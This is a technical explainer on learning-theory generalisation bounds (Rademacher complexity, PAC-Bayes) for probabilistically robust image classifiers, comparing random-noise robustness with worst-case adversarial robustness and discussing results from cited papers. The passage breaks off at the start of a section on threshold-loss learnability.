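# Generalisation bounds for probabilistically robust models: Rademacher complexity, PAC-Bayes and what they leave open

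## What is probabilistic robustness, and what would a guarantee that it generalises say?

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model's prediction stays correct when its input changes at random. In most of this literature, the model is an image classifier, which takes a picture as an array of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Sensor noise, blur from a vibrating camera mount and small differences between hospital scanners should not turn a correct label into a wrong one. A classifier that correctly labels 97 out of every 100 noisy versions of a picture has a probabilistic robustness of 0.97 on that picture.

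Interest in probabilistic robustness grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network return the wrong label. Researchers fix a set of allowed perturbations (for images, often every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range) and call a classifier adversarially robust on an image only if it stays correct under every perturbation in the set. A single failure means the classifier is not robust on that image, no matter how unlikely the perturbation is to occur by chance.

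Requiring a model to withstand every perturbation in the set is the right standard against an attacker who can search that set. Sensor noise isn't chosen to cause failures, so the useful quantity there is how often failures occur. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, Zhao (2025) distinguishes between asking whether any perturbation near the input causes a failure and asking what proportion of them do.

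Probabilistic and worst-case robustness can differ greatly for the same network. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They counted only photographs that the network classified correctly without noise. Under uniform random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, the network stayed correct 99.30% of the time. When they used its gradients to search for a failing perturbation within the same limit, it stayed correct on only 6.33% of the photographs. Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered these figures to 97.26% and 0.05%. Nearly every photograph therefore has failing perturbations close to it, but they make up a small share of the perturbations within the limit.

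Adversarial robustness is the stricter target, but choosing a model by it can be a mistake. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives an example. Suppose a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans is correct under every perturbation for 80% of them, but is often wrong under random noise on the other 20%. A second network is correct on 95% of random perturbations overall, but is correct under every perturbation for far fewer scans. If noisy equipment is the only threat, the second network misdiagnoses fewer patients.

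All such figures depend on the perturbation distribution, the distribution of the random changes. The 99.30% is for uniform noise at one radius. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that people rarely know the true distribution in practice, and that the uniform and Gaussian noise in most papers is more an illustration than a model of any real camera.

### Three losses from one number

Take a classifier h, an input x with correct label y, and a random perturbation δ. The failure probability of that input is

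p = Pr[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ],

the share of perturbations that the classifier gets wrong. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, work with the same quantity in a slightly different dress. If the two labels are +1 and −1, then the average of y·h(x + δ) over the noise equals 1 − 2p, and they call this average the probabilistically robust margin. An input with p = 0.03 has a margin of 0.94.

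Zhao defines probabilistic robustness by comparing the model's prediction on a noisy input with its prediction on the clean input, not with the correct label. Wang, Webb and Rainforth prefer to use the correct label, because a network that always returns the same wrong answer is perfectly stable but useless. Their version is needed for learning theory, which studies prediction errors.

A loss turns p into a penalty for one input. The averaged loss is the expected loss over random perturbations. With the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the averaged loss is p. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduced the threshold loss, which is 1 if p exceeds a tolerance ρ and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is the largest failure probability at which an input still counts as robust. The tail-average loss is the mean loss over the worst fraction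 ρ of perturbations, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Robey and colleagues train on it because it is easier to optimise than the threshold loss.

For an input with p = 0.03 and a tolerance of ρ = 0.05, the averaged loss is 0.03. The threshold loss is 0, because a 3% failure rate is within the tolerance. The tail-average loss is the mean loss over the worst 5% of perturbations. Failures make up 3 of those 5 percentage points, so the tail-average loss is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. In general, the tail-average of the 0-1 loss is p/ρ, capped at 1.

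The formula behind this, for a loss ℓ that varies with the perturbation, is

CVaR = the minimum over α of { α + E[ max(ℓ − α, 0) ] / ρ }.

With the numbers above, α = 0 gives 0.6 and every other α gives more. (In the notation of Robey and colleagues this is CVaR at level 1 − ρ, so a tolerance of 0.05 appears as CVaR at 0.95.)

| Failure probability p | Averaged loss | Threshold loss, ρ = 0.05 | Tail-average loss, ρ = 0.05 | Worst-case loss |
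|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The threshold loss jumps from 0 to 1 as p crosses the tolerance, while the tail-average loss rises steadily and reaches 1 when p equals the tolerance. The tail-average loss is never below the threshold loss, so a model with a low tail-average loss also has a low threshold loss. A low threshold loss doesn't guarantee a low tail-average loss, as the row for 0.05 shows.

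The choice of loss can change which model looks better over a whole dataset. Suppose one model has p = 0.03 on every input, and a second is perfect on 97% of inputs and always wrong on the other 3%. Both have an averaged loss of 0.03. At ρ = 0.05, the first model has the lower threshold loss, 0 against 0.03, but the higher tail-average loss, 0.6 against 0.03. The three losses measure different things, so a guarantee for one is not automatically a guarantee for another.

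Real networks show a milder version of this. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, Robey and colleagues measured 91.31% accuracy averaged over noise. The share of images that passed the threshold was 86.35% at a tolerance of 0.1 and 79.17% at 0.01.

### The generalisation gap

Papers use similar language for statements about p at one input and statements about generalisation, but the two are different. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness around a single input, written using a distance between two distributions. Substituting their definitions cancels the distance terms and leaves Markov's inequality: p is at most the average cross-entropy loss under noise (cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers) divided by the smallest cross-entropy that a misclassified point can have. That minimum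 is at least log 2, or about 0.69, so an average noisy loss of 0.02 around a picture means that p is at most 0.029. This bound is reasonable to train on, but it involves one input and one finished model, so it implies nothing about pictures outside the training set.

L(h) is the expected loss of classifier h on a new labelled input, and L̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples. Their standard names, used in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), are population risk and empirical risk. The generalisation gap is L(h) − L̂(h), and each of the three losses above has its own gap. If a model has an averaged loss of 2% on its training pictures and 7% on new ones, its gap is five percentage points. A small gap means that the training loss is close to the expected loss on new inputs, but both can be high. For example,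 a classifier that fails on half of all noisy pictures, in training and on new data, has a gap of zero.

People ask for generalisation in three senses, and the mathematics treats them very differently.

In the ordinary sense of generalisation, training and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the noise distribution stays the same, and the only uncertainty is whether n training examples were enough.

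The distribution may also change between training and use. The scans may come from a different hospital, or engineers may train the model with Gaussian noise and then mount the camera on a truck, where motion blurs the images. More training data from the old distribution may not help.

Generalisation across architectures concerns the model, not the data. A network's architecture is the number of layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Researchers hope that a guarantee for one architecture carries over to another, or at least that the architecture predicts the size of the gap.

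### Two layers of sampling

Estimates of ordinary accuracy have sampling error from the choice of inputs, and estimates of probabilistic robustness also have it from the choice of perturbations. Around each input, p is an average over perturbations. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so researchers draw m perturbations per input and count the failures. They estimate the averaged loss by averaging over the m perturbations of each input and then over the n inputs.

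For the 0-1 loss, the variance of that estimate is

( Var(p) + E[ p(1 − p) ] / m ) / n,

where Var(p) is how much the failure probability differs from input to input. Extra perturbations shrink only the part divided by m. Extra inputs shrink everything. That is why a single perturbation per input can do: Wang, Webb and Rainforth found m = 1 often accurate enough both for training and for evaluation. They give two reasons. Errors on individual inputs cancel in a large dataset, and most of the total comes from a minority of fragile inputs, so a poor estimate of a tiny p elsewhere hardly matters. With m = 1 the averaged loss is plain classification error on noisy data.

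This shortcut does not work for the threshold loss. For an input with p = 0.03, a single draw cannot show whether p is above 0.05. Even with 100 draws, such an input produces six or more failures about 8% of the time, and using the raw count would then wrongly classify it as non-robust. Any guarantee about the threshold loss must therefore account for error at both layers.

### Why a trained model needs more than a large sample

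Suppose someone fixes a classifier before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

From this point on, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, as is usual in learning theory, and no longer a perturbation. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is below four percentage points.

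Training breaks the assumption because the learner picks h for doing well on these examples, which biases its training loss downwards. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, explains that the simplest fix is to require the inequality to hold for all M candidate classifiers at once, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(M/δ). For 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, the term rises only to about 0.062.

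The same repair fails for neural networks. Alquier considers a small network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units whose weights can only be +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 training images and a perfect training score, the formula limits the error rate to about 5.9, or 590%. This bound is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip, which would also be vacuous.) With a million images the bound falls to 59%, still worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels at random.

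Counting networks is too crude, because most of those 2 to the power 1,000,100 networks behave alike on the data, and training would never reach most of the rest. Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayesian bounds are two ways to replace log M with something better.

### The Rademacher bound

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs on a sample. For each classifier h in the class, let g be the function that takes a labelled input and returns h's loss on it. Call the collection of all these functions G, and call the training examples z₁, …, zₙ. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. The complexity of G on this sample is

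R̂(G) = E[ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ],

where the expectation is over the coin tosses. (Strictly the maximum is a supremum, since G may be infinite.) If G holds a single function, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. If G is so rich that some classifier produces any desired pattern of 0-1 losses on the sample, the best g has loss 1 wherever the sign is plus and 0 elsewhere, and the complexity is 1/2.

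The standard bound, in the form that Wang, Webb and Rainforth use but with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every classifier h in the class satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2 R̂(G) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The left side is the expected loss on new data. The right side is the sum of the training loss, twice the complexity R̂(G), and an allowance for an unlucky sample. The allowance is small in practice (0.018 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05), so the gap between the training loss and the bound depends almost entirely on R̂(G). If R̂(G) reaches its maximum of 1/2, the complexity term alone is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

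How well the models in a class can match coin tosses limits how much their average loss can differ between the training sample and new data. To see why, imagine a second sample of the same size, drawn from the same distribution, that stands in for the unseen data. Swapping an example from one sample with an example from the other changes nothing on average, but it flips the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference between the two average losses. If no model in the class can match random signs well, the two averages therefore cannot differ by much.

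Sonoda and colleagues proved a close variant in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their version averages the complexity over possible samples and bounds the gap in both directions. They also covered linear predictors with a limit on the size of the weights, for which the complexity falls like 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves it.

Robustness enters the inequality only through the choice of loss, and hence through G, so noise does not appear in it explicitly. The same classifiers give one G with the averaged loss and another with the threshold loss, and the complexity of the two can differ a great deal. A robustness guarantee therefore requires a bound on the complexity of the robust losses, and bounding the complexity of the networks is only a first step towards it.

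An older measure, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It does not depend on the sample. For example, a class might contain the classifiers that cut a line at one place and label everything to the right positive and everything to the left negative. These classifiers can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so the class has VC dimension 1. As Raman and colleagues recall, a class is learnable from finitely many examples under ordinary 0-1 error exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

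That statement is about what some learning rule, proper or not, can achieve. A proper learner must return a classifier from the class it is given. Fitting the weights of a fixed network to training data is proper learning. Taking a majority vote over several trained networks is generally improper, because the class may not contain a single network that computes the vote. Raman and colleagues care about proper learning because it is closer to what practitioners do and its algorithms tend to be simpler.

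### The PAC-Bayesian bound

The Rademacher bound covers every classifier in the class, including terrible ones that training would never select. PAC-Bayesian bounds charge instead for how far training has moved. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with high probability, the error is close to what the bound promises.)

Before seeing any data, we choose a probability distribution Q₀ over models, called the prior, such as independent Gaussian noise around a network's initial weights. After training, we choose another distribution Q, called the posterior, which might be Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The resulting model is randomised because it draws a network from Q for each prediction. L(Q) is its average loss on new data, and L̂(Q) is its average loss on the training data.

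The cost of moving from Q₀ to Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀), the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and grows as Q concentrates on models to which Q₀ gave little weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, for every choice of Q,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

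As before, n is the number of training examples, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If Q₀ spreads its weight evenly over M models and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is log M, so it depends on the number of models much as the simple repair does. If Q can stay spread over many good models, the divergence is smaller and the bound is tighter.

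With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 5,000 adds about 0.22 to the training loss. A divergence of 100,000, twice the number of examples, adds 1 and makes the bound vacuous. The divergence can easily be that large in modern networks, which have millions of weights that can each contribute to it.

The square-root form is the readable one, and it is looser than it needs to be. It follows from a sharper inequality that *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) attributes to Langford and Seeger in 2001, with a small improvement by Maurer in 2004:

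kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The lowercase kl is the same divergence for two biased coins: kl(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The bound on the error is the largest L(Q) that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find easily. If the training loss is zero and the divergence is again 5,000, the error is at most 0.095, compared with 0.22 from the square-root bound. Alquier notes that this improvement matters particularly for deep networks, because they often fit their training data perfectly.

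To get a robustness guarantee, we use a robust loss in L and L̂, as with the Rademacher bound. This introduces a second kind of randomness, which is easy to confuse with the first. The perturbation distribution adds noise to the input, while the posterior Q adds noise to the weights. The bound needs Q even when the loss doesn't involve noisy inputs. The guarantee applies to the average loss over networks drawn from Q, so a single deployed network may do better or worse.

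### The open problem

When a model is trained for probabilistic robustness, how that robustness generalises across data distributions and architectures "remains an open challenge", according to Zhao. Zhao suggests addressing this through progress in learning theory, and gives Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayesian bounds as examples.

The tools do not quite match the challenge, because both bounds compare a training sample with fresh draws from the same distribution. This is generalisation in the ordinary sense, which Zhao's sentence leaves out. Work on it already existed in 2025. Zhao's guide credits Wang, Webb and Rainforth with showing, in theory and in experiments, that training on randomly perturbed inputs makes robustness carry over better from training set to test set.

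If the data or the noise changes, neither inequality applies as it stands. Extending either one requires an assumption about how far the new distribution can be from the old one, and the bound will be only as good as that assumption. Both bounds hold for any architecture fixed beforehand, but the architecture affects one through R̂(G) and the other through Q₀ and the divergence. These terms have to be worked out again for each design, so a small value for an 18-layer network implies nothing by itself about a 50-layer one.

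## Does averaging over random noise make robustness easier to learn than defending against the worst case?

Learning with the averaged loss is ordinary classification on noisy pictures. If each training picture gets one random perturbation and keeps its label, the n noisy pictures are an independent sample from a distribution of noisy pictures. A classifier's ordinary error rate on that distribution is its averaged 0-1 loss, so any bound for ordinary classification applies, with noisy pictures in place of clean ones.

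This trick does not work for the worst case. The worst perturbation of a picture depends on the classifier, so nobody can add it to the training set before the classifier is trained.

It is therefore plausible that robustness to noise generalises better than robustness to attack, but we can't tell from this argument how much better. In the Rademacher bound, robustness enters only through the complexity R̂(G) of the losses. To estimate the difference, we need to know how much R̂(G) changes when we average over noise and how much it changes when we take the maximum over an attacker's options.

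### Why an average is harmless and a maximum is not

Write u for a perturbation, since δ now stands for the permitted chance of failure, and ℓ_h(x, y) for the ordinary loss of classifier h. The averaged loss on a training example is E_u[ ℓ_h(x + u, y) ], so the complexity of the averaged losses is

R̂(G_avg) = E_σ[ max over h of E_u[ (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) ] ].

Moving the average over the noise outside the maximum gives

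R̂(G_avg) ≤ E_u[ E_σ[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) ] ].

In the equation, a single classifier has to match the signs on average over all draws of the noise, whereas in the inequality the best classifier can differ from draw to draw, so the value is at least as high. Suppose classifier A scores 1 on the first of two equally likely draws and 0 on the second, and classifier B does the opposite. Each averages 0.5, but picking the better one after each draw averages 1.

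The right-hand side of the inequality is the complexity of the ordinary loss on noisy inputs, with that complexity averaged over the noise. Averaging the loss over noise therefore never makes it more complex than the ordinary loss is, on average, on noisy inputs.

Comparing with clean data requires a further assumption. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) proves that averaging a loss over random transformations cannot increase its complexity if the transformations leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. Mirroring photographs roughly satisfies this condition, because a mirrored photograph is about as likely as the original. Pixel noise violates it, because noisy photographs look different from clean ones.

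The derivation fails at its first step for a maximum over perturbations. A random sign can be moved inside an average, but multiplying a maximum by −1 gives the minimum of the negated values. The perturbation that attains the maximum also changes with h, so there is no fixed set of perturbed images on which to measure the ordinary Rademacher complexity.

The inequality itself can also fail. One example has n training pictures that are far apart and a separate classifier for each of their 2ⁿ subsets. Each classifier is correct everywhere except at one point close to each picture in its subset, and no two classifiers fail at the same point. The worst-case losses then produce every pattern of 0s and 1s on the sample, so their complexity is 1/2 and the bound is vacuous. On any fixed set of perturbed pictures, at most one classifier fails on each picture, so the ordinary loss has complexity at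 most 1/√n. The averaged losses are all zero, because continuous noise has zero probability of landing on any given point.

### From losses to network outputs

Bounds for neural networks usually concern the score that a network returns, not the loss computed from it. The contraction inequality connects the two. Call a loss φ λ-Lipschitz if changing the score by some amount changes the loss by at most λ times that amount. For real-valued scores f(x), Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, gives the inequality as

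E[ max over f of Σ σᵢ φᵢ(f(xᵢ)) ] ≤ λ E[ max over f of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where each φᵢ is the loss on example i, as a function of the score. With λ = 1, the loss can move two scores closer together but never further apart, which leaves less variation for matching the signs.

The 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it is not Lipschitz for any λ. The usual substitute is the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin y·f(x) is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The steepness of this fall is 1/γ, so λ = 1/γ. The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so a bound on its average also bounds the error rate. However, a correctly classified picture counts as partly wrong if its margin is less than γ.

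A classifier with ten classes returns ten scores, but the inequality above applies to only one. Maurer proves a version for several scores, with an extra factor of √2 and an independent random sign for each score of each example.

### The bound for random noise

Wang, Webb and Rainforth combine averaging with contraction. Their theorem covers a class F of neural networks with real-valued outputs, n independent training examples, m random perturbations of each one, and a bounded loss that is λ-Lipschitz in the network's output. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every network f in F satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

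L(f) ≤ L̂ₘ(f) + 2λ · (1/m) Σⱼ R̂ⱼ(F) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Here L(f) is the expected averaged loss on new data, and L̂ₘ(f) is its estimate from the noisy training pictures. R̂ⱼ(F) is the complexity of the networks' outputs on the n pictures after each gets its j-th perturbation.

Noisy copies of one picture are not independent, so the proof treats a picture and its m copies as a single observation. The last term therefore contains n, the number of pictures, rather than nm, the total number of noisy copies.

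The theorem doesn't quite match the training and evaluation in the same paper. Wang, Webb and Rainforth train with the cross-entropy loss, which is unbounded, and report 0-1 accuracy on ten classes. Using the ramp loss and Maurer's version of the contraction lemma for several scores would remove most of this mismatch, but the constants would be larger.

They summarise the comparison with attacks as O(log d) for random noise against O(√d) for the worst case. Here d has two meanings, the number of units in the widest layer in log d and the number of input values in √d. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The logarithm comes from an upper bound on the complexity of ordinary networks, and the square root from a lower bound on the complexity of networks under attack.

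Both results appear in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018), and comparing them weakens the contrast. The logarithmic bound is also proportional to the typical length of an input (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). If we scale pixel values to have mean 0 and variance 1, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth do, a CIFAR-10 photograph has a typical length of √3,072, or about 55.4. The bound for random noise therefore also contains a factor of √d, which comes from the length of the inputs.

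Uniform noise of up to 0.157 per scaled pixel value, or roughly 8/255 before scaling, has a typical length of 5.0. Squared lengths add up, so the noise raises the typical length of a photograph only from 55.4 to 55.7. In the lower bound for attacks, the corresponding quantity rises by 16%, from 55.4 to 64.1. The difference between noise and attacks is therefore real, but much smaller than the difference between log d and √d suggests. The two bounds also apply to different classes of network, because the one for attacks puts fewer restrictions on the weights.

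### Linear classifiers under attack

For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that nearly match. The score is w·x, the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight. The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂, is at most W, and the attacker may change each input value by up to r.

The attacker's best move is to shift every input value by r in whichever direction hurts. This lowers the margin from y(w·x) to

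y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The deduction is the same for every picture, so in the Rademacher complexity only the sum of all the random signs multiplies it. That sum is typically about √n in size. With ‖w‖₂ at most W, the largest possible ‖w‖₁ is W√d, reached when all the weights are equal in size. After division by n, the attack contributes about rW√(d/n).

Writing R̂(F) for the complexity of the scores on clean inputs and R̂(F_adv) for that of the margins under attack, Yin and colleagues prove that

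max{ R̂(F), c·rW√(d/n) } ≤ R̂(F_adv) ≤ R̂(F) + rW√(d/n),

with c a constant between 0 and 1. The lower bound contains √d too, so a cleverer proof couldn't remove it.

If we limit ‖w‖₁ instead of ‖w‖₂, the deduction is at most rW, which doesn't depend on d. Yin and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Penalising ‖w‖₁ reduced the adversarial generalisation gap. They also resized the images to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels while keeping the length of every image vector the same, and found that the gap grew with the number of pixels.

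*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends these bounds to other kinds of attack. If the attacker can choose any perturbation of length at most ε, the deduction is ε‖w‖₂ and the extra term is at most εW/(2√n), which does not contain d. The √d in the bound of Yin and colleagues therefore comes from combining a per-pixel limit on the attack with a limit on the length of w, since an attacker who can change all d values by r can build a perturbation of length r√d.

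### The same length of noise, random and chosen

The comparison is fair if the noise and the attack have the same length ε. Gaussian noise with a typical length of ε has a standard deviation of ε/√d in each of the d input values. These changes mostly cancel in the sum w·u, so the noise changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√d. An attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is √d times that standard deviation, or about 55 times for d = 3,072.

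*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that this factor holds for linear classifiers in general, and approximately for neural networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input. For example, if an attack of length 1 is just enough to change a linear classifier's prediction, Gaussian noise needs a typical length of about 24 to change it 1% of the time. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses an intermediate case, in which an attacker can choose a perturbation only within k randomly selected directions. The factor is then about √(d/k), so control over 30 of the 3,072 directions reduces it from 55 to about 10.

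These results concern one fixed classifier. For the complexity of the whole class, note that the averaged loss depends on w only through the clean margin and the spread ε‖w‖₂/√d of the noisy margin. If the original loss is λ-Lipschitz, the averaged loss is λ-Lipschitz in this pair of numbers, and Maurer's inequality for several scores gives

R̂(G_avg) ≤ √2 λ ( R̂(F) + εW/(2√(dn)) ).

For an attack of length ε, ordinary contraction gives

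R̂(G_adv) ≤ λ ( R̂(F) + εW/(2√n) ).

The noise adds a term √d times smaller than the one the attack adds. The table gives the values of both terms for scaled CIFAR-10 photographs and the length of 5.0 from above.

| Contribution to the complexity | Upper bound, in units of W/√n |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs, R̂(F) | 55.4 |
| Attack of length 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Attack of up to 0.157 per pixel value | 4.4 |
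| Gaussian noise of typical length 5.0 | 0.045 |

The noise term is tiny, and even the attack terms are small compared with the contribution of the clean photographs. For linear classifiers at this scale, a bound on the generalisation gap under attack is only 5% to 8% larger than the bound without an attack.

The factor of √2 also multiplies the clean term, which brings the total for random noise to 78. This is more than the 58 for an attack of the same length, although noise is the milder threat. The simpler averaging inequality avoids this and gives a total of 55.7. An upper bound can therefore depend more on the method of proof than on the kind of perturbation.

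In this example, both extra terms appear only because ‖w‖₂ can vary within the class. If every weight vector had length exactly W, an attack of length ε would subtract the same amount from every margin, and the noise would have the same spread for every classifier. Contraction would then give λR̂(F) in both cases, with no extra term.

### The gaps that Wang, Webb and Rainforth measured

Wang, Webb and Rainforth trained a wide residual network, a 28-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tested it on the other 10,000. They compared ordinary training, training with uniform noise, and adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changed each image in seven small steps to increase the loss while keeping the total change within a set limit. The table gives training and test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, with a limit of 0.157 for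 both the noise and the attack.

| Training method | Clean (train / test) | Random noise (train / test) | PGD attack (train / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 / 92.9 | 94.9 / 89.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Random noise | 98.0 / 92.2 | 98.1 / 92.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Adversarial | 96.3 / 88.1 | 96.3 / 88.1 | 67.3 / 40.1 |

The adversarially trained network gives the cleanest comparison, because the network and the limit are the same in both tests. Its gap is 8.2 percentage points under random noise and 27.2 under attack. The network trained on noise has a gap of 5.7 points under noise and 5.8 on clean photographs. We would expect this similarity from the argument at the start of the section, since learning from noisy pictures is ordinary learning. The gap under noise was still 5.7 points (95.6% against 89.9%) when the noise in training and testing was stronger, up to 0.5 per pixel value. Adversarial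 training took about six times as long as training on noise, and the resulting network scored 4.3 points lower on noisy test photographs.

The ordinarily trained network has no generalisation gap under attack only because it misclassifies every example in both the training and test sets. PGD can miss perturbations that would cause an error, so true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the table shows.

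In a smaller experiment on MNIST, Wang, Webb and Rainforth made errors on the digit 8 count 100 times as much as other errors and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Ordinary training quickly overfitted. Training with Gaussian noise generalised far better, and the resulting network's final test loss on noisy images was lower than the ordinary network's on clean ones. Noise can evidently act as a regulariser. The bounds above do not capture this effect, because they show only that averaging does no harm.

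Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found an even larger gap under attack on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network reached 47% on the test set, about 50 points below its training accuracy. On MNIST, the same approach reached about 90% with a fairly small gap. √d is half as large for MNIST (784 pixels) as for CIFAR-10, but the gaps differ by much more than a factor of two, so dimension alone can't explain them.

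### Does a smaller bound mean a smaller gap?

The measurements agree with the direction of the bounds but do not follow from them. An upper bound limits how large a gap can be, but the actual gap may be far smaller, so the gap with the higher bound may equal the other or even be smaller. Wang, Webb and Rainforth are careful to write only that the lower bound on complexity under attack "does suggest" a larger gap.

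Some upper bounds are the same for noise and attack. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) measures the size of a class by the number of networks needed for every network in the class to be close to at least one of them at every input. If two networks have nearly the same output at every input, their losses are nearly the same under both noise and attack, so the same upper bound applies to both.

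A lower bound on complexity is more informative. Yin and colleagues point out that, up to constant factors, Rademacher complexity equals the largest generalisation gap of any model in the class. High complexity under attack therefore proves that some model in the class has a large gap, but training might never select that model. The reverse implication is more useful, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) uses it to derive a lower bound on the complexity of the worst-case losses from a large gap under attack.

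The generalisation gap under noise is not always smaller than the gap under attack. If every classifier in a class can be made to fail by some perturbation near every input, the worst-case loss is 1 on both training and test data, so its gap is zero, while the averaged loss can still overfit. This happens with the ordinarily trained network in the table, which has a gap of 5.5 points under noise and none under attack.

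To prove that worst-case robustness is harder to learn, we need a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues prove one for a simple distribution. Its two classes are centred at θ and −θ, and each input is its class centre plus Gaussian noise. The length of θ is about √d, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One training example is enough to learn a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to r, any algorithm with fewer than about r²√d/log d examples has an expected error rate close to 1/2. About r²√d examples are enough to learn a robust classifier. The attack in the proof uses just one perturbation for each class, so the difficulty doesn't depend on an attacker who adapts to each input.

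In the same model, robustness to random noise requires almost no extra data. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs only increases the distribution's standard deviation slightly, and the theorem about a single example still applies as long as the total standard deviation stays below its limit. For this distribution, robustness to noise is therefore provably easier to learn than robustness to attack, and the advantage grows with d. However, the constants are unspecified, and r²√d is only about 3.5 for r = 1/4 and d = 3,072, so this result doesn't explain why 50,000 photographs are too few.

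The advantage also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second distribution, in which every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack. If the classifier first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1, it erases any attack smaller than 1 per value and no longer needs the extra examples. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, which may be why robustness generalises so much better there.

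None of these lower bounds applies to the generalisation gap of a particular network trained on photographs. The results for linear classifiers and networks concern the complexity of a whole class of models, and those of Schmidt and colleagues concern artificial distributions. For CIFAR-10, the evidence that robustness to noise generalises better than worst-case robustness is still experimental.

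## Can requiring correctness on most perturbations make a simple class of classifiers unlearnable?

The averaging argument covers the averaged loss, but anyone who sets a tolerance ρ wants to bound the threshold loss. The threshold loss applies a cut-off after averaging, so a tiny difference in failure probability can change the loss by 1, and the argument does not control that jump.

Two results about the threshold loss seem to conflict. Robey and colleagues give a class of classifiers that, with even a very small tolerance, needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. Raman and colleagues prove that for every tolerance below 1 there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn. Such a class is learnable in the ordinary setting, so the difficulty must come from the loss.

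### A class that a small tolerance makes easy

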